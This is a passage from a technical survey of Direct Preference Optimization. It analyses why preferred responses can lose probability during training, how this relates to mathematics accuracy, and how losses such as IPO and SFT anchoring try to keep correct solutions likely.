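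$$c\Big[(1-\pi_w)\|u_w\|^2+\pi_l\|u_l\|^2+a\|h\|^2-a\,\langle u_w,u_l\rangle-\sum_{z\ne w,l}\pi_z\langle u_z,u_w-u_l\rangle\Big]$$

Here $a = 1-\pi_w+\pi_l$, and $c$ is a positive factor, equal to $\beta\sigma(-m)$ for DPO. The first three terms are never negative, but the other two can be. One measures how closely the chosen token's unembedding aligns with the rejected token's, and the other measures how closely the remaining tokens' unembeddings align with the difference between those two.

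The term $a\|h\|^2$ comes from training the unembeddings. The example leaves it out, which gives $0.4+0.4-1.0-0.3=-0.5$, the rate in the table. If the unembeddings trained as fast as $h$, the term would add $0.5h^2$, so at these probabilities the chosen token's probability would fall only while $h$ was between −1 and 1. If only the unembeddings trained, the rate would be $ca\|h\|^2$ and the chosen token's probability could not fall.

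A companion theorem covers the tokens outside the pair. The log-probability of any such token $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle u_z,u_w-u_l\rangle$, plus an amount that is the same for all of them. This may explain why "Yes" gained probability in the run that trained a preference for "No" over "Never". Subtracting one unembedding from the other removes most of what the two negative words share, and the remaining direction need not favour negative answers.

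For longer responses, the rate has further terms that depend on the hidden states at each position:

$$-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^w_k,h^l_{k'}\rangle+\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h^w_k,h^w_{k'}\rangle$$

The vector $h^w_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^l_{k'}$ is the hidden state from which it predicts token $k'$ of the rejected response. The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and compare the model's prediction errors at two positions. If both positions have the same next token, the coefficient cannot be negative. So when a step appears in both solutions in similar contexts, the inner product is large and the coefficient pushes the chosen response's probability down.

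Razin and colleagues found that most of the coefficients were positive in practice. They set them all to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\;\sum_{k'}h^l_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger drop in the probability of the chosen response. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

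To test the prediction, they computed the CHES score of every pair in UltraFeedback with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model they took five subsets of 512 pairs, at the lowest score, around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and at the highest score. They then trained the model with DPO on each subset separately, three times. Ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the subsets with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest.

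Two simpler measures, edit distance and the similarity of the final hidden states, failed the same test. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and earlier work had linked it to displacement. In subsets selected by either measure, the probability of the chosen responses mostly rose. The sentiment templates lost probability because they shared so many words, but in ordinary chat pairs, shared wording is evidently a poor indicator of how similarly a model represents two responses.

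The CHES score depends on length as well as similarity. Nearly all the inner products between hidden states are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B), so a longer rejected response adds positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. The subset test therefore shows that the score predicts displacement, but it doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of length. When Razin and colleagues filtered training data by CHES score, they used a length-normalised version.

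Other pairs in the training set can further lower a chosen response's probability. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that, if responses do not influence one another, a DPO step raises the probability of any response that wins more often in the data than the model's current margins imply. A chosen response that appears in only one pair wins every time, so its probability should always rise. It did rise when they took one step on a single pair, but many chosen responses became less likely when they took one step on a whole dataset, which they attribute to similarities in meaning across pairs. Their single-pair result does not contradict the one-token experiments, because whether one pair is enough to lower the chosen response's probability depends on how the model represents the two responses.

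### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues describe the same interference without reference to the model's internal structure. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so for a small step

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad\Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

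with a positive constant $C$. They call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response depends on the other's gradient. There are three possible outcomes:

- The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.
- Both fall, if the inner product lies above $\|g_w\|^2$ and below $\|g_l\|^2$.
- Both rise, if it lies above $\|g_l\|^2$ and below $\|g_w\|^2$.

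In the one-number example the gradients are 0.5 and 1.5, and their product is 0.75. The formulas give $0.25-0.75=-0.5$ and $0.75-2.25=-1.5$, as before. They also imply that the chosen response can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall together.

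The formulas hold for any model and any pair, so they can be used to predict when the chosen response will lose probability, but they don't explain why two gradients overlap. In the sentiment experiment, Yuan and colleagues traced the overlap to particular tokens. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some of the shared words were almost identical. Two mathematics solutions that share their connecting text and differ in a few numbers could show the same pattern.

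### What pushing down an unlikely response does

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, focuses on the rejected response and describes a "squeezing effect" that arises when training lowers the probability of something the model was already unlikely to write. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and we apply one training step of size 1 whose only objective is to lower the log-probability of the last token. Because of the softmax function, the step raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities, by 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03. The new probabilities are about 0.958, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002. The first token gains probability, while the second loses more than half of its probability even though the step did not target it.

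The effect is weaker when the rejected responses are on-policy, because the model already assigns them more probability. Ren also describes a related form of displacement under GRPO.

Squeezing alone cannot explain displacement. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO also pushes the chosen token up, and that with single-token responses and a fixed hidden state, this push always outweighs the squeeze. In longer responses, the two effects act at different positions, so the upward push may not offset the squeeze. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* nevertheless treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon.

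*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the correct solution's drop in probability to training the model to make rejected answers less likely, which makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

For a task with one correct answer, squeezing could help or harm performance because it favours the answer that is already most likely. It should reinforce right answers on problems the model usually solves and wrong ones on problems it usually fails. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the push against rejected responses also contributes to DPO's advantage over SFT on data unlike the training set.

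Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, name three patterns in DPO training: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation into merely suppressing those responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the training pairs. They derive them from the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The ratio of the two slopes is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_l}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_w}=-\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

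As the rejected response's probability $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to that probability grows very large, while the slope with respect to the chosen response's probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO then loses its ability to steer the chosen response.

This derivation is weaker than it looks, because the imbalance depends on the unit of measurement. The slopes with respect to log-probabilities are always equal in size, at $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$. The slope with respect to a tiny probability is steep because even a small absolute change in that probability is a large relative change. The same objection applies to the paper's claim that reward models avoid the problem. The paper measures the reward model's slopes with respect to rewards, and DPO's slopes are equally balanced when measured with respect to its implicit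 rewards.

Their simulation is better evidence. They trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then declined, while responses outside the pairs gained. The decline was mildest when both responses in a pair started out fairly likely, as on-policy responses do. But they trained the network on the same pairs hundreds of times, whereas developers usually make one or a few passes over their data.

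### A few tokens carry much of the fall

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same drop in the total can come from very different changes to individual tokens. A drop of 10 could mean that each of 200 tokens lost 0.05, or that one token lost 10 and the rest didn't change.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that real falls are closer to the second kind. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and compared each token's log-probability with its value under the reference model. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But for the token that fell furthest in each response, the most common change was around −10, which divides its probability by about 22,000.

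They suggest that very unlikely tokens cause these jumps, because such tokens dominate the gradient. This would explain why a model can write better answers while the chosen responses become less likely. If a chosen response contains a word that the model would almost never use at that point, making that word even less likely hardly changes what the model writes.

The same fall in probability could matter more in mathematics if the very unlikely token is the number a solution depends on. Solutions the model wrote itself (on-policy solutions) should contain few such tokens, but solutions from a textbook or a stronger model may contain many. Im and colleagues studied chat responses, so their results do not show which tokens lose probability in a mathematics solution.

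### Whether displacement causes the lost accuracy

Razin and colleagues interpret the drops in mathematics scores after DPO as catastrophic displacement. They argue that only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement must be harmful. But a test such as GSM8K gives credit for every solution that reaches the right number, so accuracy can even rise while the chosen solution loses probability. Suppose a model has four ways to respond to a problem:

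| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen solution, correct | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Another correct solution | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Rejected solution, wrong | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Another wrong solution | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The chosen solution has lost half its probability, but accuracy has risen from 50% to 85%. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves benchmark scores, and infer that displacement may often be benign in such cases.

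The results of Im and colleagues show that a drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses is only loosely connected to scores on tests with one correct answer. DPO lowered that likelihood for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet the model's score on MMLU rose by 4.7 points. Its score on the easier set of ARC science questions fell by 9.5 points, and its average over seven multiple-choice tests fell by 3.3.

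They also added a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses in a pair close to its starting value, and this reduced the displacement. The average change across the seven tests went from −3.3 to +3.0 points for Llama, and also improved for the other two models. This is some evidence for a causal link, but the new loss also averaged log-probabilities over the length of each response, which standard DPO does not do. With SimPO, which already does this averaging, the same penalty helped Llama but increased OLMo-7B's drop from 0.7 to 4.8 points. None of the seven tests required a written solution to a mathematics problem.

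Performance can also collapse when the chosen responses don't lose probability. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank responses by their average log-probability per token, using lists of driving decisions ordered by the severity of their consequences. Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt". The chosen responses lost a great deal of probability in that run. In Gemma-2-9B they became slightly more likely, but 11 of 12 saved samples still consisted largely of forms of the word "crash".

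Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that training adds to the hidden states at every position in both chosen and rejected responses. In four runs that collapsed, this shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the margin between them by at most 2.7 on average. The loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it did little to prevent the shift. Adding the shift to the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model made the copy collapse too, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

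Standard DPO produced the same kind of shift but no collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues consider displacement harmless unless the lost probability concentrates on one or a few tokens. Their study is the strongest causal evidence in this literature, but it concerns a model that can no longer write, which is a much cruder failure than making more arithmetic mistakes.

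Yan and colleagues tested mathematics by training two Baichuan2 models with DPO on pairs in which the chosen and rejected solutions could each be on-policy or off-policy. The off-policy chosen solutions came from the MATH dataset, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. GPT-4 was given the standard solution and graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

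| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Fully on-policy pairs gave both models their best result and the slowest fall in the probability of rejected solutions. Yan and colleagues take this as support for their account, and the 13B results fit it well. In the 33B model, however, fully off-policy pairs came second and raised the score by 2.1 points, although the theory predicts that they would do the most damage. The four sets of pairs also differ in who wrote the solutions, how good they are and how easy it is to tell them apart, and any of these differences could affect accuracy even without displacement.

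The other evidence for these theories comes from chat responses, summaries, sentiment labels, refusals and driving decisions. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* did track the probability of chosen solutions in mathematics, to justify an extra term in its loss function. The theories explain well why a chosen response can lose probability, but the claim that this lowers mathematics scores is mostly an inference.

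### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test would start with correctness pairs and a model that loses accuracy when trained on them, such as the Qwen2 model that collapsed in *Full-Step-DPO*. Before and after training, researchers would sample a few hundred solutions to each problem and use a verifier to estimate the combined probability of the correct ones. Sorting the remaining samples into wrong answers and answers in the wrong format would show how much of the lost probability went to each.

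They would then train several copies of the model on pairs from the same problems. The pairs would have similar lengths but different CHES scores, so displacement would be greater in some copies than in others. Every copy would stop at the same margin and the same KL divergence from the reference model, because a copy that had changed less would probably keep more of its accuracy. If displacement causes the damage, the copies whose chosen solutions lost the most probability should also lose the most accuracy across several random seeds. If all the copies lose about the same amount of accuracy, the drop in the chosen solutions' probability is more likely a side effect of training that changes the model too much.

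The intervention in *ECHO* suggests that researchers could also measure the average shift in hidden states that DPO produces on mathematics problems, then add it to the original model and subtract it from the trained one. If the shift causes the drop in accuracy, accuracy should fall in the original model and recover in the trained one, while random shifts of the same size should have neither effect.

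## Why a comparison is a poor signal when answers are right or wrong

Likelihood displacement can make a correct solution less likely even when every label is right. Other criticisms of preference training concern the comparison itself, because a preference label records only which of two answers a person or a judge model preferred, not whether either is right. Critics argue that this lowers accuracy in three ways: the label may reflect style more than correctness, the DPO loss has no stopping point when the same answer is always preferred, and a model can learn to rank solutions without learning to write them.

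### Labels that follow style

Preference training makes a model more likely to produce the features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. In chat pairs, those features include tone, length and presentation. If they often determine which solution to a mathematics problem is chosen, the model will learn them instead of learning to get the answer right.

In many pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the labeller has to choose between them on other grounds. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems and writes two independent solutions to each. Both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so only 32% of the pairs will contain one right answer and one wrong one. If the model solves 95% of problems, that share falls to 9.5%. In practice it is lower still, because a model tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same problem.

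When two responses are both correct, a preference between them can count against careful reasoning. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) took 50 questions from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks and picked two correct responses to each. One response backtracked, stopping to question and redo earlier steps, and the other went straight to the answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the labeller, preferred the direct response in a large majority of cases. This is a reasonable choice on any single question, since most of the backtracking that Zhao and colleagues found in responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, served no purpose. But a model that never backtracks cannot recover from a mistake on a harder problem.

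Labels for general quality are also noisy. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), people agree with UltraFeedback's labels only 59% to 68% of the time, and GPT-4 often gave both responses in a pair the same score. Removing pairs that a separate reward model ranked the other way improved DPO's results on almost all benchmarks, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. But agreement is only a rough guide to correctness, because two judges can favour the same wrong answer.

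RM-Bench is a more direct test. It pairs a better answer with a worse one in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each answer comes in a plain version, a longer version and a longer version with formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the worse answer does in hard pairs. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, ran the test on four Mistral and Llama models trained with DPO. These models ranked the better answer first in 90% to 92% of easy pairs, 55% to 59% of pairs with matching styles and only 13% to 19% of hard pairs. They usually preferred the more elaborate answer, even when it was worse. The results do not include the same models before DPO, so they don't show how much of this bias came from the training.

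Reward models have similar biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists biases related to length, the number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds a preference for the writing style of particular language models. On average, this preference accounts for about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses, but for some language models it accounts for 4% to 16%.

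Judges also struggle to detect errors in mathematics. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell a correct formal proof from an incorrect one. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof in 46% to 72% of pairs, depending on which of five types of error the wrong proof contained, and GPT-5.2 did so in 26% to 46%. CompassJudger-14B, a model built for judging, scored 100% when the wrong proof contained stray Python code but 2% when it was long-winded. Several small models scored close to zero on every type, so the benchmark probably counts ties or unusable verdicts as errors, and 50% may not be the right baseline for guessing. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judges were too lenient on university-level proofs written in ordinary language. The judges routinely gave partial credit for a valid proof of an unrelated theorem.

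Errors in code follow a similar pattern. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model that scores groups of programs without running them. In 347 groups, the highest-scoring program failed its tests. These programs were 28% longer than the top-scoring programs that passed and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. In another 166 groups, the lowest-scoring program was correct, and these programs were about half as long as the lowest-scoring incorrect ones. These counts don't show how often the reward model makes such mistakes.

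*Whether or Where?* (2026) presents evidence that reward models are right more often than not on most tasks, but it also found exceptions. It examines best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wrong answers outweighed right ones in the top eighth of scores in only six of 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, but all six were on one programming test, MBPP+. With two of these reward models, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, choosing from more programs lowered the share of correct choices by about 17 percentage points. A developer who used their scores to label pairs would often mark a broken program as chosen.

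Pairing a right answer with a wrong one removes this problem, but Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, question whether that matters much. They had Nemotron-4B write solutions to about 3,500 mathematics problems, then used DPO to train the larger Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pair. Its average mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong, and to 71.9% when both were wrong. Training on reversed pairs, with a wrong solution chosen over a right one, also raised the score, to between 71.9% and 73.0%.

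Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning and less from the final answer. This does not explain the reversed pairs well, because correct solutions should contain better reasoning on average, so training the model to avoid them should have lowered its score. All four gains were under 2 points and may come from something all four sets of pairs shared, such as extra training on mathematical text. Training on pairs with random labels would test this. Correct labels may also matter more when a model has more room to improve. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO on right and wrong solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 38.8% to 47.9%.

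### Preferences that never vary

Accurate labels create a different difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two rewards from how often one response beats the other. Suppose the chosen response wins a share $p$ of all comparisons with the rejected one. At a margin of $m$, the average DPO loss and its slope are

$$L(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad L'(m)=\sigma(m)-p$$

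The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at $\sigma(m)=p$, which gives $m=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the chosen response wins 80% of the time, the best margin is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Above that margin, the 20% of comparisons it loses push the margin down more than the 80% it wins push it up.

If the chosen response always wins, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(m)-1$, which is negative at every finite margin $m$. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimizes it. This is the normal case for correctness pairs, since a verifier gives the same pair the same label every time. It is also common in chat data, because most datasets contain each pair only once, with one label. A pair that 40% of people would have labeled the other way then looks like a certain win.

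Changing beta does not solve the problem, because training still has no margin at which to stop. The chosen response can add only a limited amount to the margin, because its log-probability cannot rise above zero. In the clips problem, the chosen solution starts at −20, so at a beta of 0.1 it can add at most 2. Any further growth has to come from pushing the rejected solution's probability towards zero. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which DPO often left even the preferred responses with a probability near zero.

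In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued against DPO on the grounds that no finite KL penalty can offset an infinite gap in reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises another point from their paper, that the separate reward model in the older procedure was itself an important restraint, which DPO removes.

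One reply is that a wrong solution should have a probability near zero. Another is that training ends long before the margin $m$ becomes extreme. The push on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so it weakens as the margin grows. If nothing else affects the margin, the time needed to go from zero to $m$ is proportional to $m+e^m-1$, so reaching a margin of 5 takes about seven times as long as reaching 3. The limit of an infinite margin is therefore irrelevant when training makes only one pass over the data.

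Large finite margins do occur, however. In Yuan's study of exact-format tasks, the margin ended at 6.7, which corresponds to a win rate of 99.9%. At that point, the updates' effect on the probabilities of other responses is a greater danger than the wrong solution becoming too unlikely. A stopping point would limit such side effects.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed one in identity preference optimization (IPO). The usual objective, under the Bradley–Terry model, maximises the log-odds of winning, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1, and keeps the KL penalty. For a single pair, the resulting loss is

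$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\frac{m}{\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the DPO margin before scaling by beta. The loss is zero when $h = 1/(2\beta)$, a scaled margin of one half, and rises again if $h$ grows further. At a beta of 0.1, the loss stops widening the gap once the chosen response has gained 5 in log-probability relative to the rejected one. If the labels for a pair sometimes disagree, their effects partly cancel, and the best value becomes $h=(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, where $p$ is the fraction of labels that favor the chosen response. The table compares the two losses at a beta of 0.1.

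| How often the chosen response wins | Best DPO margin | Best IPO margin | Relative change in log-probability, DPO | Relative change in log-probability, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 | no limit | 5.0 |

A synthetic experiment supports the theory. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in a bandit problem, where a learner picks from a fixed set of options, and that IPO could avoid this.

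IPO also has weaknesses. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that using one target gap for every pair sets it too high when two responses are close in quality and too low when they are far apart. This matters less for correctness pairs, which always match a right answer with a wrong one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the more serious objection that IPO limits the gap between two responses but not how far each one moves. If the log-probability of the chosen solution to the clips problem fell from −20 to −25 and that of the rejected one fell from −20 to −30, the gap would equal the target of 5 and the IPO loss would be zero, even though the correct solution had become 148 times less likely.

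The benchmark results do not show that IPO protects accuracy. In Li's controlled comparison on GSM8K, IPO scored higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and lower at 7 billion. Deng and colleagues trained four models on chat pairs with each method, and the MATH scores differed by at most half a point. If unlimited margins were the main cause of the drop in math accuracy, IPO should have done clearly better, because its loss sets a fixed target for the margin.

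### Ranking solutions and writing them

The last of the three arguments applies even if the labels are right and the margins stay moderate. The DPO loss compares two solutions, but a model's math score depends on all the correct solutions it might write, including many that aren't in any training pair. A model can therefore get better at ranking solutions without getting better at writing correct ones.

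Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to produce them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B with the DPO loss on pairs of valid and invalid routes, and used the change in each route's log-probability as its reward. On new networks, the model ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. When asked to write routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks in its training data.

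They also proved that the reward of every correct response can exceed that of every incorrect one by at least $\delta$ even if the model's chance of writing a correct response has grown by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 148. A model that started with a one-in-a-million chance could then rank every pair correctly and still succeed only about once in 6,700 attempts.

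But the same condition implies that the odds of a correct answer must rise by at least that factor. If a model already solves a problem half the time, its odds rise from 1 to at least 148, which means an accuracy above 99%. Many models solve problems like those in GSM8K fairly often, so a perfect ranking of all possible responses would mean nearly perfect accuracy on them. The Hamiltonian example is extreme because the model so rarely succeeds at the start.

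In practice, training covers only a few of the possible responses, and what a model learns from them may not carry over to the rest. Razin and colleagues found that the rewards implied by a language model's own probabilities depend heavily on the exact tokens. Raising the reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. After training on UltraFeedback, these implicit rewards were less reliable than an ordinary reward model on paraphrased and translated responses. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, so the problem is more with changes in wording than with changes in subject. Because a correct solution can be worded in many ways, an improvement limited to one wording adds little to the total probability of a correct answer.

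Deng and colleagues tested AMaPO, a variant of SimPO that sets a separate target margin for each pair, with a larger margin for pairs that the model ranks worse than the batch average and no extra margin for pairs that it already ranks better. They report a significant improvement in ranking accuracy on mathematics and code alongside a "huge drop" on MATH, and suggest a gap between identifying an accurate response and generating one. Their tables support these claims much less strongly than their description implies.

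| Starting model | Ranking, mathematics | Ranking, code | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B SFT | 54.7, 55.0 | 53.0, 52.5 | 2.5, 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B SFT | 55.2, 55.5 | 52.3, 53.2 | 4.2, 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.4, 54.2 | 52.4, 52.0 | 2.2, 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.0, 55.0 | 52.7, 53.6 | 8.2, 7.8 |

Ranking accuracy changed by less than 1 point in every case and stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. AMaPO's gains in ranking came mainly from chat and safety. Its MATH scores were lower than SimPO's for all four models, but three of the four differences were under half a point. The table has no scores from before preference training, so it cannot show that MATH accuracy fell, let alone that better ranking caused a fall.

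*V-STaR* (2024) provides better evidence. It uses DPO on correct and incorrect solutions to train a verifier, a model that picks the best of 64 solutions written by another model. Within 2,000 updates, the verifier became much better at picking solutions, but its own ability to solve problems began to decline after a small number of updates.

One model can learn to write solutions and judge them without this conflict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trains a model to do both with ordinary next-token prediction, and the model writes its verdicts in words. The resulting verifiers were significantly better than those trained with DPO. The conflict in *V-STaR* therefore seems to come from using a solution's probability as the verdict on it. A DPO model can mark a solution as wrong only by becoming less likely to write it, which can also affect other solutions. A model that writes its verdict in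 words can reject a solution without changing that solution's probability.

### Unlimited comparisons without errors

Better data would answer many of these criticisms, so a natural question is whether enough comparisons could always identify the best model. Zhao and colleagues prove that they cannot, even if developers can request any comparison they like and every label is right. The proof relies on a simplified picture of training:

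- Pretraining has already given the model a fixed set of $m$ strategies, and further training changes only which strategy it applies to which question.
- The model cannot tell all questions apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.
- The value of a response is a matter of degree, and a label shows which response is more valuable but not by how much.
- The training method has to work for every possible way of assigning values, including the least favourable.

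Under these assumptions, any method that learns only from comparisons will sometimes produce a model far worse than the best one available. The ratio of the best model's average value to the learned model's can be as large as some constant times $\sqrt m$.

The proof divides the questions into groups that the model cannot tell apart and assigns a different preferred strategy to each. Any mixture of strategies the trained model adopts rarely uses at least one of these. The comparisons are consistent with the choice of strategy mattering a great deal for that group and hardly at all for the others, in which case the trained model does badly.

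Comparison labels leave out information, as a small example shows. A model has two strategies, A and B, and must use the same one for three questions that it can't tell apart.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: value of A, B | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.3, 1.9 |
| Second case: value of A, B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.6 | 2.3, 0.8 |

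In both cases, A wins the first two questions and B wins the third, but B is the better strategy in the first case and A in the second. Collecting more labels would not show which strategy is better, because they would only repeat the same three verdicts.

If labellers disagreed more often on close calls, and did so in a known way, their disagreement could provide the missing information. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real labels are so regular. They also show that, under another version of the Bradley–Terry model, the possible loss grows in proportion to $m$ even when the labels vary.

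The result does not apply to answers that are either right or wrong, as long as labellers can declare a tie. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, strategy A beats strategy B only when A is right and B is wrong, and every win is worth 1. A's wins minus its losses therefore equal the number of questions A answers correctly minus the number B answers correctly. This also holds within any group of questions that the model treats alike, so comparisons are enough to find the best policy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest telling labellers to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better.

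Ordinary preference data rarely allow ties, and the problem returns when labellers have to choose. Suppose a direct strategy and a backtracking strategy both solve seven of ten questions, backtracking alone solves two more, and the direct strategy alone solves the last one. If ties are allowed, backtracking wins by two to one, which is consistent with its solving nine questions against eight. If labellers must always pick a winner and prefer the direct response when both are right, the direct strategy wins by eight to two. Preference pairs based on correctness avoid this by leaving out questions where both answers are right or both are wrong.

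The theorem therefore cannot explain why DPO sometimes fails on correctness pairs. It is more relevant to a chat model that learns from mathematics and conversation together. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result motivated by this kind of trade-off. Comparisons within each prompt don't show whether fixing a factual error in one response matters more than improving the style of a response to another prompt. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response. Models trained with these judgements did better on Arena-Hard than models trained on comparisons alone.

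These are worst-case results, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that comparisons may still lead to a policy that is close to the best. Adding a few numerical scores also helps a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that uses such scores to keep the loss within a constant factor for any number of strategies $m$, and the number of scores it needs grows only as $\log^2 m$. When a question has one correct answer, a verifier's verdict is already a score of this kind.

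## Keeping the absolute probability of correct solutions high

DPO uses a verifier's verdict only to decide which of two solutions should become more likely relative to the other. Several remedies use the verdict more directly, changing the loss or the choice of pairs so that the absolute probability of a solution known to be correct holds steady or rises.

The clips problem is a quick test of whether a loss protects correct solutions. In case A, the correct solution's log-probability fell from −20 to −25 and the wrong one's fell to −35. In case B, the correct solution's log-probability rose to −15 and the wrong one's fell to −25. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but a loss that protects correct solutions should be lower in case B.

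### What each loss holds in place

Let $\Delta_w$ be the change in the chosen solution's log-probability relative to the reference model, and let $\Delta_l$ be the same change for the rejected solution. The DPO margin is then $m=\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$.

The simplest anchoring term is the SFT loss on the chosen solution. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* adds it in this form:

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

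The constant $\alpha$ sets the term's strength, and dividing by the number of tokens $|y_w|$ turns the log-probability into an average per token. The term has no target level, so it keeps rewarding a higher probability until the model would write that exact solution every time.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a floor instead:

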